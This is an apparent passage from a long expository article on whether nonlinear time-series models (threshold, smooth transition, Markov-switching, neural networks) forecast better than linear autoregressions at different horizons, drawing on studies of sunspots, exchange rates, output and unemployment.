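Tong had already compared forecasts of the sunspot numbers over a longer stretch and found the opposite order, with the linear model having the smaller MSFE at all but the shortest horizons. *A Monte Carlo study of the forecasting performance of empirical SETAR models* (Clements and Smith, 1997) describes the comparison. Tong fitted both models to data from 1700 to 1920 and forecast the years 1956 to 1979. The linear model had nine lags, and the threshold model had three lags in one regime and eleven in the other, the same specifications Terui and van Dijk later used.

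The threshold model forecast the troughs of the cycle better and the peaks worse, and large misses at the peaks count heavily in the MSFE. Clements and Smith add that the unusual, very steep rise in sunspots in 1956 probably worsened the threshold model's forecasts more than the linear model's.

Tong's 24 years cover about two sunspot cycles, while ten years cover less than one. Both periods are short, but the longer comparison deserves more weight, and it contradicts the claim on the series that seemed to support it most. The contrast between peaks and troughs also suggests that the phase of the cycle may matter more than the horizon. Terui and van Dijk mention that Tong proposed switching between a linear model and a threshold model depending on whether the series was rising or falling. In data that Clements and Smith simulated from a threshold model of sunspots, that model's advantage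 over a linear one was largest at the first step.

### Exchange rates at one, four and eight quarters

Exchange rates offer a better test, because the studies use more forecasts and economists have a reason to expect the pattern. The usual benchmark is the random walk, which predicts no change. It is a linear model with nothing to estimate, an AR(1) with a slope of 1 and a constant of zero. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that models using economic variables could not forecast exchange rates better than the random walk, and later researchers have spent decades trying to beat it.

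Altavilla and De Grauwe (2006), in *Forecasting and Combining Competing Models of Exchange Rate Determination*, conclude that linear models tend to forecast better at short horizons, especially when the exchange rate is near its long-run equilibrium. They find that nonlinear models forecast better at longer horizons, especially when the rate is far from equilibrium. They use quarterly rates of the dollar against the euro, the pound and the yen from 1970 to 2005. They first estimated the models on data up to the end of 1989, then moved the starting date of the forecasts forward one quarter at a time, which produced 62 forecasts one quarter ahead and 54 eight quarters ahead.

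The table shows their RMSFEs for 1992 to 2005, in units of roughly 1% of the exchange rate. The spectral model forecasts linearly from the cycles in past changes. The error-correction model is also linear, but it adds differences in output, inflation and interest rates between the two countries. In the smooth transition model, which is exponential and usually called ESTAR, the exchange rate behaves differently near equilibrium than it does far above or below it. In the Markov-switching model, the average rate of change switches between two states.

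| Horizon | Model | Euro | Pound | Yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | Random walk | 4.16 | 3.66 | 5.10 |
| | Spectral | 4.40 | 3.66 | 5.09 |
| | Error-correction | 6.41 | 5.10 | 5.19 |
| | Smooth transition | 4.28 | 3.63 | 5.02 |
| | Markov-switching | 5.76 | 5.29 | 6.05 |
| 4 quarters | Random walk | 9.97 | 7.74 | 10.69 |
| | Spectral | 11.60 | 8.93 | 13.03 |
| | Error-correction | 18.10 | 8.79 | 10.13 |
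| | Smooth transition | 9.88 | 7.89 | 11.46 |
| | Markov-switching | 10.97 | 8.45 | 11.93 |
| 8 quarters | Random walk | 15.23 | 11.47 | 16.53 |
| | Spectral | 15.61 | 11.67 | 17.72 |
| | Error-correction | 17.47 | 9.66 | 16.64 |
| | Smooth transition | 11.41 | 10.89 | 18.00 |
| | Markov-switching | 10.46 | 8.13 | 11.51 |

The Markov-switching model's results fit the claim very well. Its error was 19% to 45% larger than the random walk's one quarter ahead, but about 30% smaller eight quarters ahead. Altavilla and De Grauwe found these differences significant for all three currencies at both horizons, using a version of the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two models' average losses differ by more than chance would explain.

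The smooth transition model fits this pattern less well. It had the best average rank of all the models at one quarter, where a nonlinear model should struggle. At eight quarters it was 25% better than the random walk for the euro, 5% better for the pound and 9% worse for the yen. These results are a problem for the case because this model represents a stronger pull toward equilibrium when the exchange rate is far from it. The linear error-correction model also did not do well at short horizons. The advantage credited to linear models at one quarter comes from the random walk and the spectral model.

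The long-horizon figures also show signs of error. For all three currencies, the Markov-switching model's error is smaller at eight quarters than at four. A forecaster could then have improved the four-quarter forecast by ignoring the latest year of data and reusing the forecast made a year earlier. That is possible in a short sample but strange for a series so close to a random walk. Altavilla and De Grauwe also give the random walk's eight-quarter error for the yen as 161.55 over 1992–1998, about half of the full period. An error that large would put the full-period figure above 100, but they report 16.53. The pound figures have the same inconsistency on a smaller scale.

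The evidence for the claim about distance from equilibrium is indirect. Altavilla and De Grauwe compare calm and turbulent periods, but they do not sort forecasts by how far the exchange rate was from equilibrium at the time of the forecast. From 1995 to 1998, which were calm years for the European currencies, the random walk had the best average rank one quarter ahead, as they would expect. From 2001 to 2005, when the three currencies rose against the dollar, the Markov-switching model ranked first eight quarters ahead for every currency.

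Their combined forecast had the smallest error for every currency at four and eight quarters. It gives more weight to models with smaller past errors and, unlike Terui and van Dijk's, uses separate weights for each horizon. But as written, the formula for the weights includes errors up to the quarter before the one being forecast. In an eight-quarter forecast, seven of those errors would not yet be known when the forecaster had to choose the weights.

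### Why the pull should be stronger far from equilibrium

The economic argument concerns the real exchange rate, which is the nominal rate adjusted for price levels in the two countries. Under purchasing power parity, the real rate should return to a fixed level in the long run. If goods are much cheaper in one country, traders can profit by buying them there and selling them in the other, which narrows the price difference. But when the difference is smaller than the cost of shipping the goods, traders have no reason to act, and the real rate drifts like a random walk. Once the difference exceeds that cost, trade pulls the rate back.

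A band threshold model represents this with a slope of 1 inside the band and a return to the nearest edge outside it. An ESTAR model makes the change between the two gradual. *The out-of-sample forecasting performance of nonlinear models of real exchange rate behavior* (Rapach and Wohar, 2006) gives two reasons to expect a gradual change: traders do not all adjust at the same moment, and monthly or quarterly data blur the timing further.

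Kilian and Taylor (2001), in *Why is it so Difficult to Beat the Random Walk Forecast*, doubt that trading costs can explain swings as large as the dollar's long overvaluation in the 1980s. They add an explanation based on disagreement among currency traders. Nobody can observe the equilibrium rate, so a trader who thinks the euro should be worth about a dollar may be unsure whether $0.95 is too low but will be fairly certain that $0.70 is. Well-informed traders therefore hold back near equilibrium, and people trading on rumours and chart patterns move the rate. As the rate moves away from equilibrium, more of the informed traders agree that it is wrong and bet on its return.

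A simple version of the ESTAR model shows what this implies for forecasts. Let $z_t$ be the percentage deviation of the real rate from equilibrium, and let

$$z_{t+1} = e^{-\gamma z_t^2} z_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.0001$, a deviation of 5% shrinks by only 0.01 percentage points in the next quarter, a deviation of 20% by 0.8 points and one of 40% by 5.9 points. If a typical quarterly shock is 5 points, the random walk is hard to beat one quarter ahead unless the deviation is very large. Over eight quarters, mean reversion shrinks a 20% deviation by 4.5 points, nearly six times as much as in one quarter, while the typical accumulated shock would grow less than threefold, to about 14 points. Small misfits of the same sign add up faster than the noise, as in the accumulation formula.

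Kilian and Taylor tested this on seven currencies against the dollar, using quarterly data from 1973 to 2000. Predictability relative to the random walk rose sharply as they lengthened the horizon from one quarter to several years. For six of the seven currencies, forecasts at two or three years were significantly better than the random walk. But these tests used models fitted to the whole period. When Kilian and Taylor used only the data a forecaster would have had at the time, they could not establish beyond reasonable doubt that their forecasts were better. They attribute this partly to the low power of such tests on a short record and partly to how rarely exchange rates move far from equilibrium.

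### A slow linear return does much the same

Beating the random walk at long horizons does not show that the pull is nonlinear. Any model in which the real rate returns to its mean, including an ordinary AR(1) with a slope just below 1, should do so. If the slope is $\rho$ and the variance of the series is $V$, the random walk's MSFE at horizon $h$ is $2V(1-\rho^h)$. The MSFE of the correct AR(1) forecast is $V(1-\rho^{2h})$. Dividing the second by the first gives

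$$\frac{V(1-\rho^{2h})}{2V(1-\rho^h)} = \frac{1+\rho^h}{2}$$

This ratio starts just below 1 and falls towards one half as the horizon grows. If half of any deviation disappears in five years, the linear forecast's MSFE is 6% lower than the random walk's at one year, 12% lower at two years and 25% lower at five.

*Real Exchange Rate Forecasting and PPP* (Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek, 2015) compares a linear model with a random walk, using monthly real exchange rates from 1975 to 2012 for nine economies, each measured against a basket of trading partners. The linear model assumes that the exchange rate returns to its average over the previous 15 years, with a half-life fixed at five years rather than estimated. It beat the random walk for every currency except the Australian and Canadian dollars. On average, its mean squared forecast error was 3% lower than the random walk's at one year, 9%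 lower at two years and 23% lower at five.

The next table compares the pull in this linear model with that in the ESTAR example. The ESTAR figures come from its skeleton, which is the model with the shocks set to zero. Shocks would strengthen the pull somewhat on average, because it is disproportionately strong for large deviations.

| Initial deviation | ESTAR, 1 quarter | Linear, 1 quarter | ESTAR, 8 quarters | Linear, 8 quarters |
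|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 5.9 | 1.4 | 19.4 | 9.7 |

The two models make nearly the same forecasts at a deviation of 20%, and at 10% they differ by less than two points after two years. They differ greatly only at 40%. To show that the nonlinearity improves forecasts, a study would have to compare ESTAR with a linear model that also returns to the mean, using data that include some very large deviations.

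Estimation error can also be mistaken for nonlinearity. When Ca' Zorzi and colleagues estimated the slope of the linear model from each 15-year window, it forecast considerably worse than the random walk. They show that this would happen even if the true process were an AR(1). By their approximation, with a true half-life of five years, estimating the coefficients adds about 4.4 times the monthly shock variance to the squared forecast error two years ahead. Ignoring the return to the mean, as the random walk does, adds only about 2.6 times that variance. An estimated linear model can therefore fail at long horizons even when the series is linear.

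A broader survey of the evidence also favours linear models. *Exchange rate predictability* (Jackson and Magkonis, 2024) collected 8,413 published forecast errors, each divided by the error of a random walk, and estimated how the features of a study affect this ratio. The ratio was about 5% higher for nonlinear methods than for simple linear regressions. It fell by roughly 2% with each extra year of horizon, but the paper estimated this effect for all models together, so nonlinear models could be worse on average and still improve more than linear ones as the horizon grows.

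*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, identifies a flaw in the benchmark that much of this research uses. Many researchers forecast monthly or quarterly averages and compare their forecasts with the previous average. The exchange rate on the last day of the month is more up to date, so it is harder to beat. The paper lists Kilian and Taylor and Ca’ Zorzi and colleagues among those who used the easier benchmark. For monthly price-adjusted rates against a basket of currencies, the harder benchmark typically had an RMSFE 3% lower at one month and 1% lower at six months, with no difference from twelve months on. This casts some doubt on the short-horizon gains that Ca’ Zorzi and colleagues report, but hardly affects their results at two and five years.

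The Reserve Bank study also tested its own linear forecasts against the harder benchmark for 83 countries between 2004 and 2022, using only data available at the time. It found evidence that exchange rates against a basket of currencies were predictable in up to half of the countries, but nominal rates between pairs of currencies still behaved like random walks.

Comparing nonlinear models with estimated linear autoregressions addresses the question more directly than comparing them with the random walk. A study subtitled *The case of the South African Rand* used the rand's real exchange rates against the dollar and the pound from 1970 to 2012, and found that neither a band threshold model nor an ESTAR model forecast significantly better than a linear autoregression. Kilian and Taylor's point about rare departures applies here too, since a few decades may contain only one or two deviations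 large enough to distinguish the models. Longer records make nonlinearity easier to detect. Pavlidis, Paya and Peel (2012), in *Forecast evaluation of nonlinear models*, found significant evidence of smooth transition dynamics in long records of the pound's real rate against the dollar and the franc. Even where such dynamics exist, modelling them is likely to improve forecasts much only when the exchange rate is already far from equilibrium.

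## The case that nonlinear models win early, in some regimes, and then lose their lead

In many comparisons, the nonlinear model instead forecasts better for the first few steps, often only from certain states of the series, and then the linear model catches up. This makes sense because knowing the current regime helps predict the next few values in a way that a single set of weights cannot capture. That knowledge goes out of date as the series moves on, and on most stationary series both forecasts end up near the mean.

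### Simulations from published threshold models

Real series are rarely long enough to measure forecast accuracy many steps ahead, so Clements and Smith used artificial ones. They collected threshold models that other researchers had fitted to exchange rates, US and UK output, the UK savings ratio, lynx and sunspots. They treated each model as the true process and generated 1,000 series from it with normally distributed shocks. They fitted a linear autoregression to all but the last stretch of each series and used it to forecast that stretch. They computed the threshold model's forecasts by averaging 500 simulated futures. In one version of the experiment, the forecaster knows the threshold model exactly. In the other, the forecaster knows only the number of regimes and must estimate the threshold, the delay, the number of lags and the coefficients.

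This design favours the threshold model because the nonlinear behaviour of the past always recurs in the forecast period. Researchers often explain a nonlinear model's poor forecasts by saying that such behaviour did not recur.

The table gives the linear model's MSFE divided by the threshold model's, so a figure above 1 means the threshold model did better. The GNP series is quarterly growth in US gross national product, a measure of output.

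| Series | Threshold model | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GNP (quarters) | Known | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | – |
| | Estimated | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 | – |
| Lynx (years) | Known | 1.78 | 1.90 | over 2 | 1.48 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| | Estimated | 1.40 | 1.51 | – | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sunspots (years) | Known | 1.40 | 1.34 | – | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
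| | Estimated | 1.31 | 1.24 | – | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

When the true model is known, nonlinear forecasts start ahead and then lose their lead on all three series. The lead on GNP lasts two quarters, while the leads on lynx and sunspots are much larger and fade over a decade. When the model has to be estimated, the lead on lynx roughly halves and the lead on sunspots shrinks only a little. On GNP, the linear model becomes better at every horizon, even though a threshold model generated the data. Clements and Smith found that choosing the number of lags from the data was particularly harmful.

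The estimated GNP model forecasts poorly at ten quarters, even though both forecasts should be close to the mean by then. The difference at ten quarters is not statistically significant, even with 1,000 series, whereas the smaller difference at one quarter is. A few very bad forecasts probably account for much of the ten-quarter difference, as would happen if some of the estimated models were close to explosive.

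### How long the lead lasts

The threshold model's lead on GNP ends suddenly because the model switches regimes with a two-quarter delay. In this model, which follows one by Potter, the regime in any quarter depends on whether growth two quarters earlier was above zero. The forecaster therefore already knows the regime for the next two quarters. The regime in the third quarter depends on growth that has not happened yet, and the gain drops from 22% to 1%.

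In five other series in the study, the known threshold model's lead is also statistically significant for exactly as many steps as the delay.

| Series | Delay | Gain at step 1 | Last step with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian lira against the dollar, weekly | 1 | 3% | 1 |
| Japanese yen against the dollar, weekly | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| UK GDP growth, annual | 1 | 7% | 1 |
| US GNP growth, quarterly | 2 | 17% | 2 |
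| Sterling against the dollar between the wars, weekly | 3 | 10% | 3 |
| UK savings ratio, quarterly | 4 | 10% | 4 |

All six models describe growth rates or changes, which depend only weakly on their own past. Once the regime is unknown, the forecaster can do little better than assume the usual mix of regimes. The lynx model also has a delay of two, but the population moves through a fairly regular cycle, so the forecaster can predict the regimes. This makes the model's lead last much longer. Ten years ahead, the known threshold model still predicted the correct side of the threshold for 73% of outcomes, compared with 67% for the linear model.

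The daily exchange rate between the French franc and the German mark is the one clear exception to the pattern of nonlinear models losing their lead. When the threshold model is known rather than estimated, its gain over a random walk dips from 10% at one day to 7% at two, then grows to 19% at 20 days. European governments kept this rate within a band in the early 1990s, and the gain comes from days when the rate starts in the upper regime, where it rises from 48% to 79% as the horizon lengthens. An AR(3), unlike a random walk, can include a pull back towards the middle of the band, and the threshold model's gain over it in the upper regime shrinks from 22% to 8%. When Clements and Smith estimated the threshold model, its overall gain over the random walk at 20 days fell to 4%, and it did 3% worse than the AR(3).

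Chappell and colleagues, who had proposed the franc–mark model, reported gains over the random walk of nearly 50% at five days and 350% at ten. Their forecasts covered ten weeks in early 1992, which contain only five separate ten-day periods. In the simulations, where the same model generates the data, the gains are 8% and 12%, so most of the originally reported gains must have been luck.

The franc–mark study also differs from the others because it forecasts the level of the series instead of its changes. Clements and Smith note that scoring changes tends to make a model's gains look smaller. The level of GNP ten quarters from now is the current level plus ten quarters of growth, so a better forecast of growth in the first two quarters still improves the forecast of the level, although errors in the other eight dilute the benefit. Part of the fading lead on GNP therefore comes from scoring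 each quarter's growth separately.

### The regime at the time of the forecast

An average over all forecasts can hide a nonlinear model's large gain in one regime. Least squares weights every observation equally, so the common regime largely determines the linear model, which fits worst in the rare regime.

Suppose that 78% of quarters are expansions and that average growth in expansions exceeds average growth in recessions by one standard deviation of the shocks. A linear model with no lags always forecasts the overall average, which is 0.22 standard deviations from the expansion mean and 0.78 from the recession mean. Its MSFE exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the regime by 5% in expansions, 61% in recessions and 17% overall. More than three quarters of the extra error comes from the 22% of quarters that are recessions. A linear model with lags would do better, because recent growth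 gives some indication of the regime.

Clements and Smith grouped the forecasts by the regime in effect when each was made, then scored each group separately. The table gives the one-step-ahead ratios. For the last three series, the percentages of time are derived from how often each model forecast the correct regime.

| Series | Regime | Share of time | Known | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GNP | Contraction | 24% | 1.35 | 1.00 |
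| | Expansion | 76% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Japanese yen | Middle | 10% | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| | Outer two | 90% | 1.02–1.03 | 0.99–1.00 |
| UK savings ratio | Lower | 37% | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| | Upper | 63% | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| UK GDP | Lower | 37% | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| | Upper | 63% | 1.17 | 0.88 |

For GNP forecasts made in a contraction, the threshold model with known parameters gains about 35% at both one and two quarters. In an expansion it gains 8% at one quarter and 17% at two. The difference between regimes is even sharper for the yen, where a 15% gain remains when the parameters are estimated but disappears by the second week. For UK GDP, unlike the other two series, the larger gain is in the more common regime.

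Estimating the threshold model's parameters also makes it less accurate in expansions, the common regime. For GNP, its errors in expansions are considerably larger than the linear model's, even though it has more data for that regime. In contractions it only matches the linear model, so a forecaster who used it only then would have gained nothing.

### US output and unemployment

Gains on actual data have been smaller. Clements and Smith describe a study by Tiao and Tsay (1994), who compared an AR(2) with a two-regime threshold model on quarterly growth in US GNP. The threshold model's overall gain was largest three quarters ahead, at 6%. For forecasts made in recession, the gain was as much as 15%. But about 78% of the quarters were in the other regime, where the two models forecast about equally well.

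The best-known comparison on unemployment is by Montgomery, Zarnowitz, Tsay and Tiao (1998), who forecast the US rate up to five quarters ahead from 1968 to 1993. *Superior Forecasts of the U.S. Unemployment Rate Using a Nonparametric Method* (Golan and Perloff, 2002) reprints their forecast errors relative to those of its own model. The ratios below divide a linear model's figure by a nonlinear model's, so a ratio above 1 again favours the nonlinear model. The plain linear model is an AR(1) for the quarterly change in unemployment. The seasonal version adds terms that link each quarter to the same quarter in earlier years.

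| Comparison | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters | 5 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear ÷ threshold | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Seasonal linear ÷ threshold | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Plain linear ÷ Markov-switching | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The result depends heavily on the choice of linear model. The threshold model's lead over the plain linear model grows with the horizon, as in the previous case, but it has no lead over the seasonal one. Montgomery and colleagues also scored forecasts for contractions separately, and in those periods both nonlinear models beat the linear benchmark several quarters ahead. Since the Markov-switching model was clearly worse overall, it must have lost a good deal of accuracy in expansions. These results support the claim that the gain is concentrated in certain regimes, but not the claim that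 it comes early.

In more recent unemployment data, the gain comes in a different phase of the cycle. Tsay and Chen forecast one quarter ahead from 1998 to 2015. The linear model's MSFE was 13% larger than the threshold model's when unemployment had just fallen by about 0.07 percentage points or more, and 3% smaller in all other quarters. The regime with the gain covered about half of the forecasts and was not a recession.

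Other studies of US unemployment also have mixed results. In *Forecasting Asymmetric Unemployment Rates* (1998), Rothman found that several nonlinear models beat the linear one, but the results were sensitive to whether he first transformed the series to make it stationary. In *The Current Depth-of-Recession and Unemployment-Rate Forecasts*, Parker and Rothman added a measure of the current recession's depth to an AR(2) model. The measure was statistically significant in the data used to fit the model, but it did not significantly improve forecasts of later data.

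Golan and Perloff report by far the largest early lead. Their method finds past stretches that resemble the last four quarters and averages what happened next, giving more weight to the closest matches. The seasonal linear model's MSFE was 3.8 times as large as their method's at one quarter ahead and 1.4 times as large at five. However, they seem to have tuned the method on the same forecasts they used to judge it. They chose to match four quarters because this gave the smallest error one quarter ahead, and the error they quote for that choice, 0.02, is the same as in the main comparison. Matching three quarters gave an error of 0.08, about the same as the threshold model's.

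A nonlinear model can also have its largest lead about a year ahead if it uses information from outside the series. *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity* (Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2025) forecasts US GDP growth with a separate regression for each horizon, using the latest growth rate and the probability of a recession at that horizon. This probability is estimated from the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which tends to narrow or turn negative before recessions. The model beat a linear autoregression from three to seven quarters ahead when judged against final GDP figures from 1981 to 2015. At four quarters, its MSFE was 13% lower overall and 27% lower in recessions. However, the model lost to the autoregression at every horizon when judged against the first published figures.

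Over the whole period, the term spread adds little unless the model uses it nonlinearly. When Kotchoni and Stevanovic added the spread to the linear autoregression, its MSFE at four quarters fell by only about 1%, and their nonlinear model's was still 12% lower. In recessions, the nonlinear model was more accurate than the linear model with the spread at some horizons and less accurate at others, so its overall advantage came largely from normal times. They explain that in normal times the recession probability is close to zero, so the nonlinear forecast hardly changes with small movements in the spread, while the linear forecast always changes in the same proportion.

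Their comparison with Markov-switching models fits the usual pattern better. In recessions, those models forecast more accurately at one and two quarters but fell behind at three and four. A Markov-switching model identifies a recession only after a large change in GDP, which helps it forecast the next quarter or two but gives no early warning. Official recession dates come out about a year late, too late to help a forecaster choose between the models.

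### Predicting the gain from how long regimes last

If each period's regime were independent of the one before, a linear model should forecast about as well as a threshold model. Clements and Smith therefore devised an indicator of regime persistence, hoping it would predict how much a threshold model gains over a linear one.

They counted how often each series from a threshold model stayed in a given regime for two consecutive periods. They then built a linear autoregression by averaging the regimes' coefficients in proportion to the time spent in each regime, and simulated it many times. If the threshold series' count fell outside the middle 95% of the counts from the linear simulations, they classed its persistence as inconsistent with a linear model. The indicator is the percentage of series classed this way.

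For a linear series the indicator should be about 5%. In a trial with 100 observations and two regimes with slopes of 0.3 and 0.6, it was 23% for the lower regime, and with slopes of 0 and 0.9 it was 93%.

The indicator distinguishes the series with large gains from most of those with small ones. The indicator is 69% and 61% for the two lynx regimes, and 73% and 32% for sunspots. For US GNP it is 21% in contractions and 16% in expansions, and for the UK savings ratio it is only 4% and 10%. Among the lira's three regimes, it is highest in the middle one, at 22%, and this is the regime where the threshold model gains.

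But UK GDP has values of 53% and 26%, far above those for US GNP, and its threshold model gains just 7% for one year. The franc–mark rate has values below 1% in both regimes, even though its known model gains about 10%. Clements and Smith conclude that other factors must matter. One is probably how much the regimes' forecasts differ relative to the size of the shocks, which the indicator does not measure. The franc–mark result may arise because a linear series that is close to a random walk also spends long periods on one side of a threshold, so persistence alone cannot distinguish the two models.

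### Scoring direction and uncertainty

A model with a larger MSFE can still predict turning points better, so Clements and Smith also recorded how often each model forecast the correct regime. In their GNP simulations, about 250 of the 1,000 outcomes two quarters ahead were contractions. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Model | Contractions forecast correctly | False alarms |
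|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 | 24 |
| Threshold, known | 56 | 37 |
| Threshold, estimated | 62 | 69 |

The linear model almost never forecasts a contraction, because its forecasts stay close to average growth, which is positive. The estimated threshold model correctly forecasts ten times as many contractions, although its MSFE is slightly larger. It also gives nearly three times as many false alarms, and more than half of the contractions it forecasts do not happen. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed recession is compared with a false alarm. One weakness of scoring by direction is that it treats a forecast that narrowly misses the threshold the same as one that is badly wrong.

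A threshold model can also describe uncertainty better, because its shocks can have a different variance in each regime. This can improve interval forecasts, which give a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, and density forecasts, which give the probability of every possible outcome. If the shocks are larger in one regime, the linear model's intervals will be too narrow in that regime and too wide in the other.

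Clements, Franses and Smith (1999), in *On SETAR Non-linearity and Forecasting*, examined whether standard tests would detect such faults in a linear model's forecasts. They generated series from simple threshold models, fitted linear and threshold models to the first 100 values, and forecast one step at a time, re-estimating after each new value. Even with 200 forecasts, and shocks twice as large in one regime as in the other, the tests of interval forecasts rejected the linear model in at most 26% of samples. The main test of density forecasts rejected it in at most 15%.

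They had more success with a test of whether the linear model's errors were normally distributed, which rejected that model in up to 77% of samples. But the test also rejected the threshold model in about a fifth of samples, even though the threshold model had the correct form. *On SETAR non‐linearity and forecasting* (Clements, Franses and colleagues, 2003), the published version of the study, concludes that interval and density tests are unlikely to expose a linear model's faults in macroeconomic samples of typical size.

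### How strong the nonlinearity must be

Clements and colleagues also tested how far apart the regimes must be before the threshold model's point forecasts are detectably better. They measured the nonlinearity's strength by the average p-value of a linearity test on the first 100 values, where a smaller p-value means stronger evidence against a linear model. The last two columns give the percentage of samples in which the threshold model's MSFE was significantly smaller at the 5% level.

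| Difference between regimes | Shocks | Average p-value | 100 forecasts | 200 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 0.49 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 in the constant | Unequal | 0.35 | 5% | 6% |
| 1.25 in the constant | Unequal | 0.21 | 12% | 19% |
| 0.6 in the slope | Unequal | 0.19 | 12% | 19% |
| 1.25 in the constant | Equal | 0.08 | 29% | 52% |
| 1 in the slope | Equal | 0.06 | 21% | 39% |
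| 1 in the slope | Unequal | 0.03 | 44% | 74% |

With a hundred forecasts, or 25 years of quarterly data, the test detects the threshold model's advantage in fewer than half of the samples, even when the slope is −0.7 in one regime and 0.3 in the other. An insignificant result at the first step is therefore weak evidence that the linear model is just as good.

A much more sensitive test checks whether combining the threshold and linear forecasts would be more accurate than using the linear forecast alone. With 100 forecasts, it detected an improvement in 93% of samples in the strongest case and in 42% of samples when the constants differed by 1.25 and the shocks were unequal.

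Clements and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models' one-quarter forecasts of US GNP growth up to 1990. They then fitted a threshold model to the full record and used it to generate artificial GNP series. With 100 forecasts from each series, the test of equal accuracy favoured the threshold model in only 27% of samples, while the more sensitive test detected useful information in its forecasts in 83%.

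## The case that linear models hold their own at every horizon

Some forecasters doubt that nonlinear models are worth the trouble at any horizon. They claim that, with ordinary amounts of data, a linear autoregression forecasts about as well as a nonlinear model, even if recessions differ from expansions or exchange rates behave differently far from equilibrium. De Gooijer and Kumar reviewed the field in 1992 and found no clear evidence that nonlinear models forecast better. Ramsey later titled a paper *If Nonlinear Models Cannot Forecast, What Use Are They?* In *Forecasting economic and financial time-series with non-linear models*, Clements, Franses and Swanson (2003) suspected that little had changed since the 1992 review.

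### Comparisons on hundreds of series

Comparing models across many series makes it harder to favour one by picking the series where it wins. In *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, Stock and Watson (1999) used data from 1959 to 1996 to forecast 215 monthly US series, ranging from production and consumption to credit and stock returns. They tested 63 methods, of which 49 were individual methods and the rest were combinations of them. The nonlinear methods were logistic smooth transition models and small neural networks, which add a few S-shaped functions of past values to a linear autoregression.

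According to Kock and Teräsvirta, Stock and Watson started with 120 months of data and then made new forecasts every month for 1, 6 and 12 months ahead, using a separate model for each horizon. They replaced any forecast outside the range of the past data with the sample mean. Earlier researchers had called a similar rule an "insanity filter".

Such a rule mainly helps nonlinear models, which occasionally produce absurd forecasts. In a simulation by Kock and Teräsvirta based on sunspots, one neural network's iterated forecasts five steps ahead had an RMSFE 181 times that of the true model, because a few of them exploded. With a filter, the ratio was 1.5.

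Even with this protection, no single nonlinear model beat the best linear ones. The best neural network ranked about tenth, and the best smooth transition model usually ranked lower. The best individual method was a linear autoregression fitted to either the level of a series or its changes, depending on the result of a preliminary test.

The nonlinear models did much better when their forecasts were combined. One month ahead, a combination of all their forecasts was among the five most accurate methods in just over half of the cases, by far the highest share for any method. A method ranked at random would be in the top five in 8% of cases. At 6 and 12 months, the combination's share fell to between 30% and 34%, about the same as the share for a combination of all the linear forecasts.

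Averaging cancels part of the estimation error in any set of forecasts, but the linear combination had this benefit too, so the nonlinear combination's lead at one month suggests that the series contained some useful nonlinearity. Kock and Teräsvirta conclude that this nonlinearity was too diffuse for any single model to capture. The lead had faded by six months, which also fits the view that nonlinear models beat linear ones at short horizons. The study therefore supports the sceptics' doubts about individual nonlinear models more than their doubts about nonlinearity itself.

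In *Instability and non-linearity in the EMU*, Marcellino (2002) ran a similar comparison on 480 monthly series from 11 euro area countries. He had less data, from 1982 to 1997, and forecast 1, 3 and 6 months ahead from the start of 1994. Averaged over all the series, a linear autoregression had the smallest MSFE at every horizon, and the best neural network ranked 35th of 58 models. This held even for the 134 series whose coefficients appeared to change over time.

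But Marcellino also counted which model forecast each series best, and a linear model did so for only about a third of the series. He takes this as evidence of substantial instability and nonlinearity. The next table shows the share of series that each class forecast best and its share of the 58 models. Marcellino puts smooth transition models in the same class as autoregressions whose coefficients drift over time.

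| Class | Share of models | Series won, 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 38% | 36% | 31% | 37% |
| Drifting or smooth transition | 36% | 38% | 38% | 29% |
| Neural network | 26% | 27% | 27% | 32% |

The shares are close to what Marcellino would have found by picking each winner at random from the 58 models. With fewer than four years of forecasts per series, many of the wins were probably due to chance.

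He also points to the large gains from nonlinear models on some series. The table below gives the MSFE of three forecasts, each divided by the MSFE of a linear autoregression with four lags. The "best tenth" and "worst tenth" figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles of this ratio across the series.

| Forecast | Horizon | Best tenth | Median | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth transition | 1 month | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
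| | 3 months | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| | 6 months | 0.60 | 1.03 | 2.23 |
| Neural network | 1 month | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| | 3 months | 0.78 | 1.14 | 2.09 |
| | 6 months | 0.48 | 1.30 | 4.13 |
| No change | 1 month | 0.88 | 1.24 | 2.24 |
| | 3 months | 0.77 | 1.22 | 3.04 |
| | 6 months | 0.44 | 1.27 | 4.56 |

Six months ahead, the neural network cut the MSFE relative to the autoregression by at least 52% for a tenth of the series. The no-change forecast, which is linear and has no parameters to estimate, cut it by at least 56% for a tenth of the series. Large gains over the autoregression are therefore weak evidence of nonlinearity. Many may come from series that the autoregression forecast badly for some other reason, such as a drifting level.

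Unemployment is a partial exception. On average across the ten countries with data, an autoregression with drifting coefficients forecast changes in unemployment best at one month, and smooth transition models did best at three and six months. Linear models had the smallest average errors for growth in industrial production.

### Testing for linearity first

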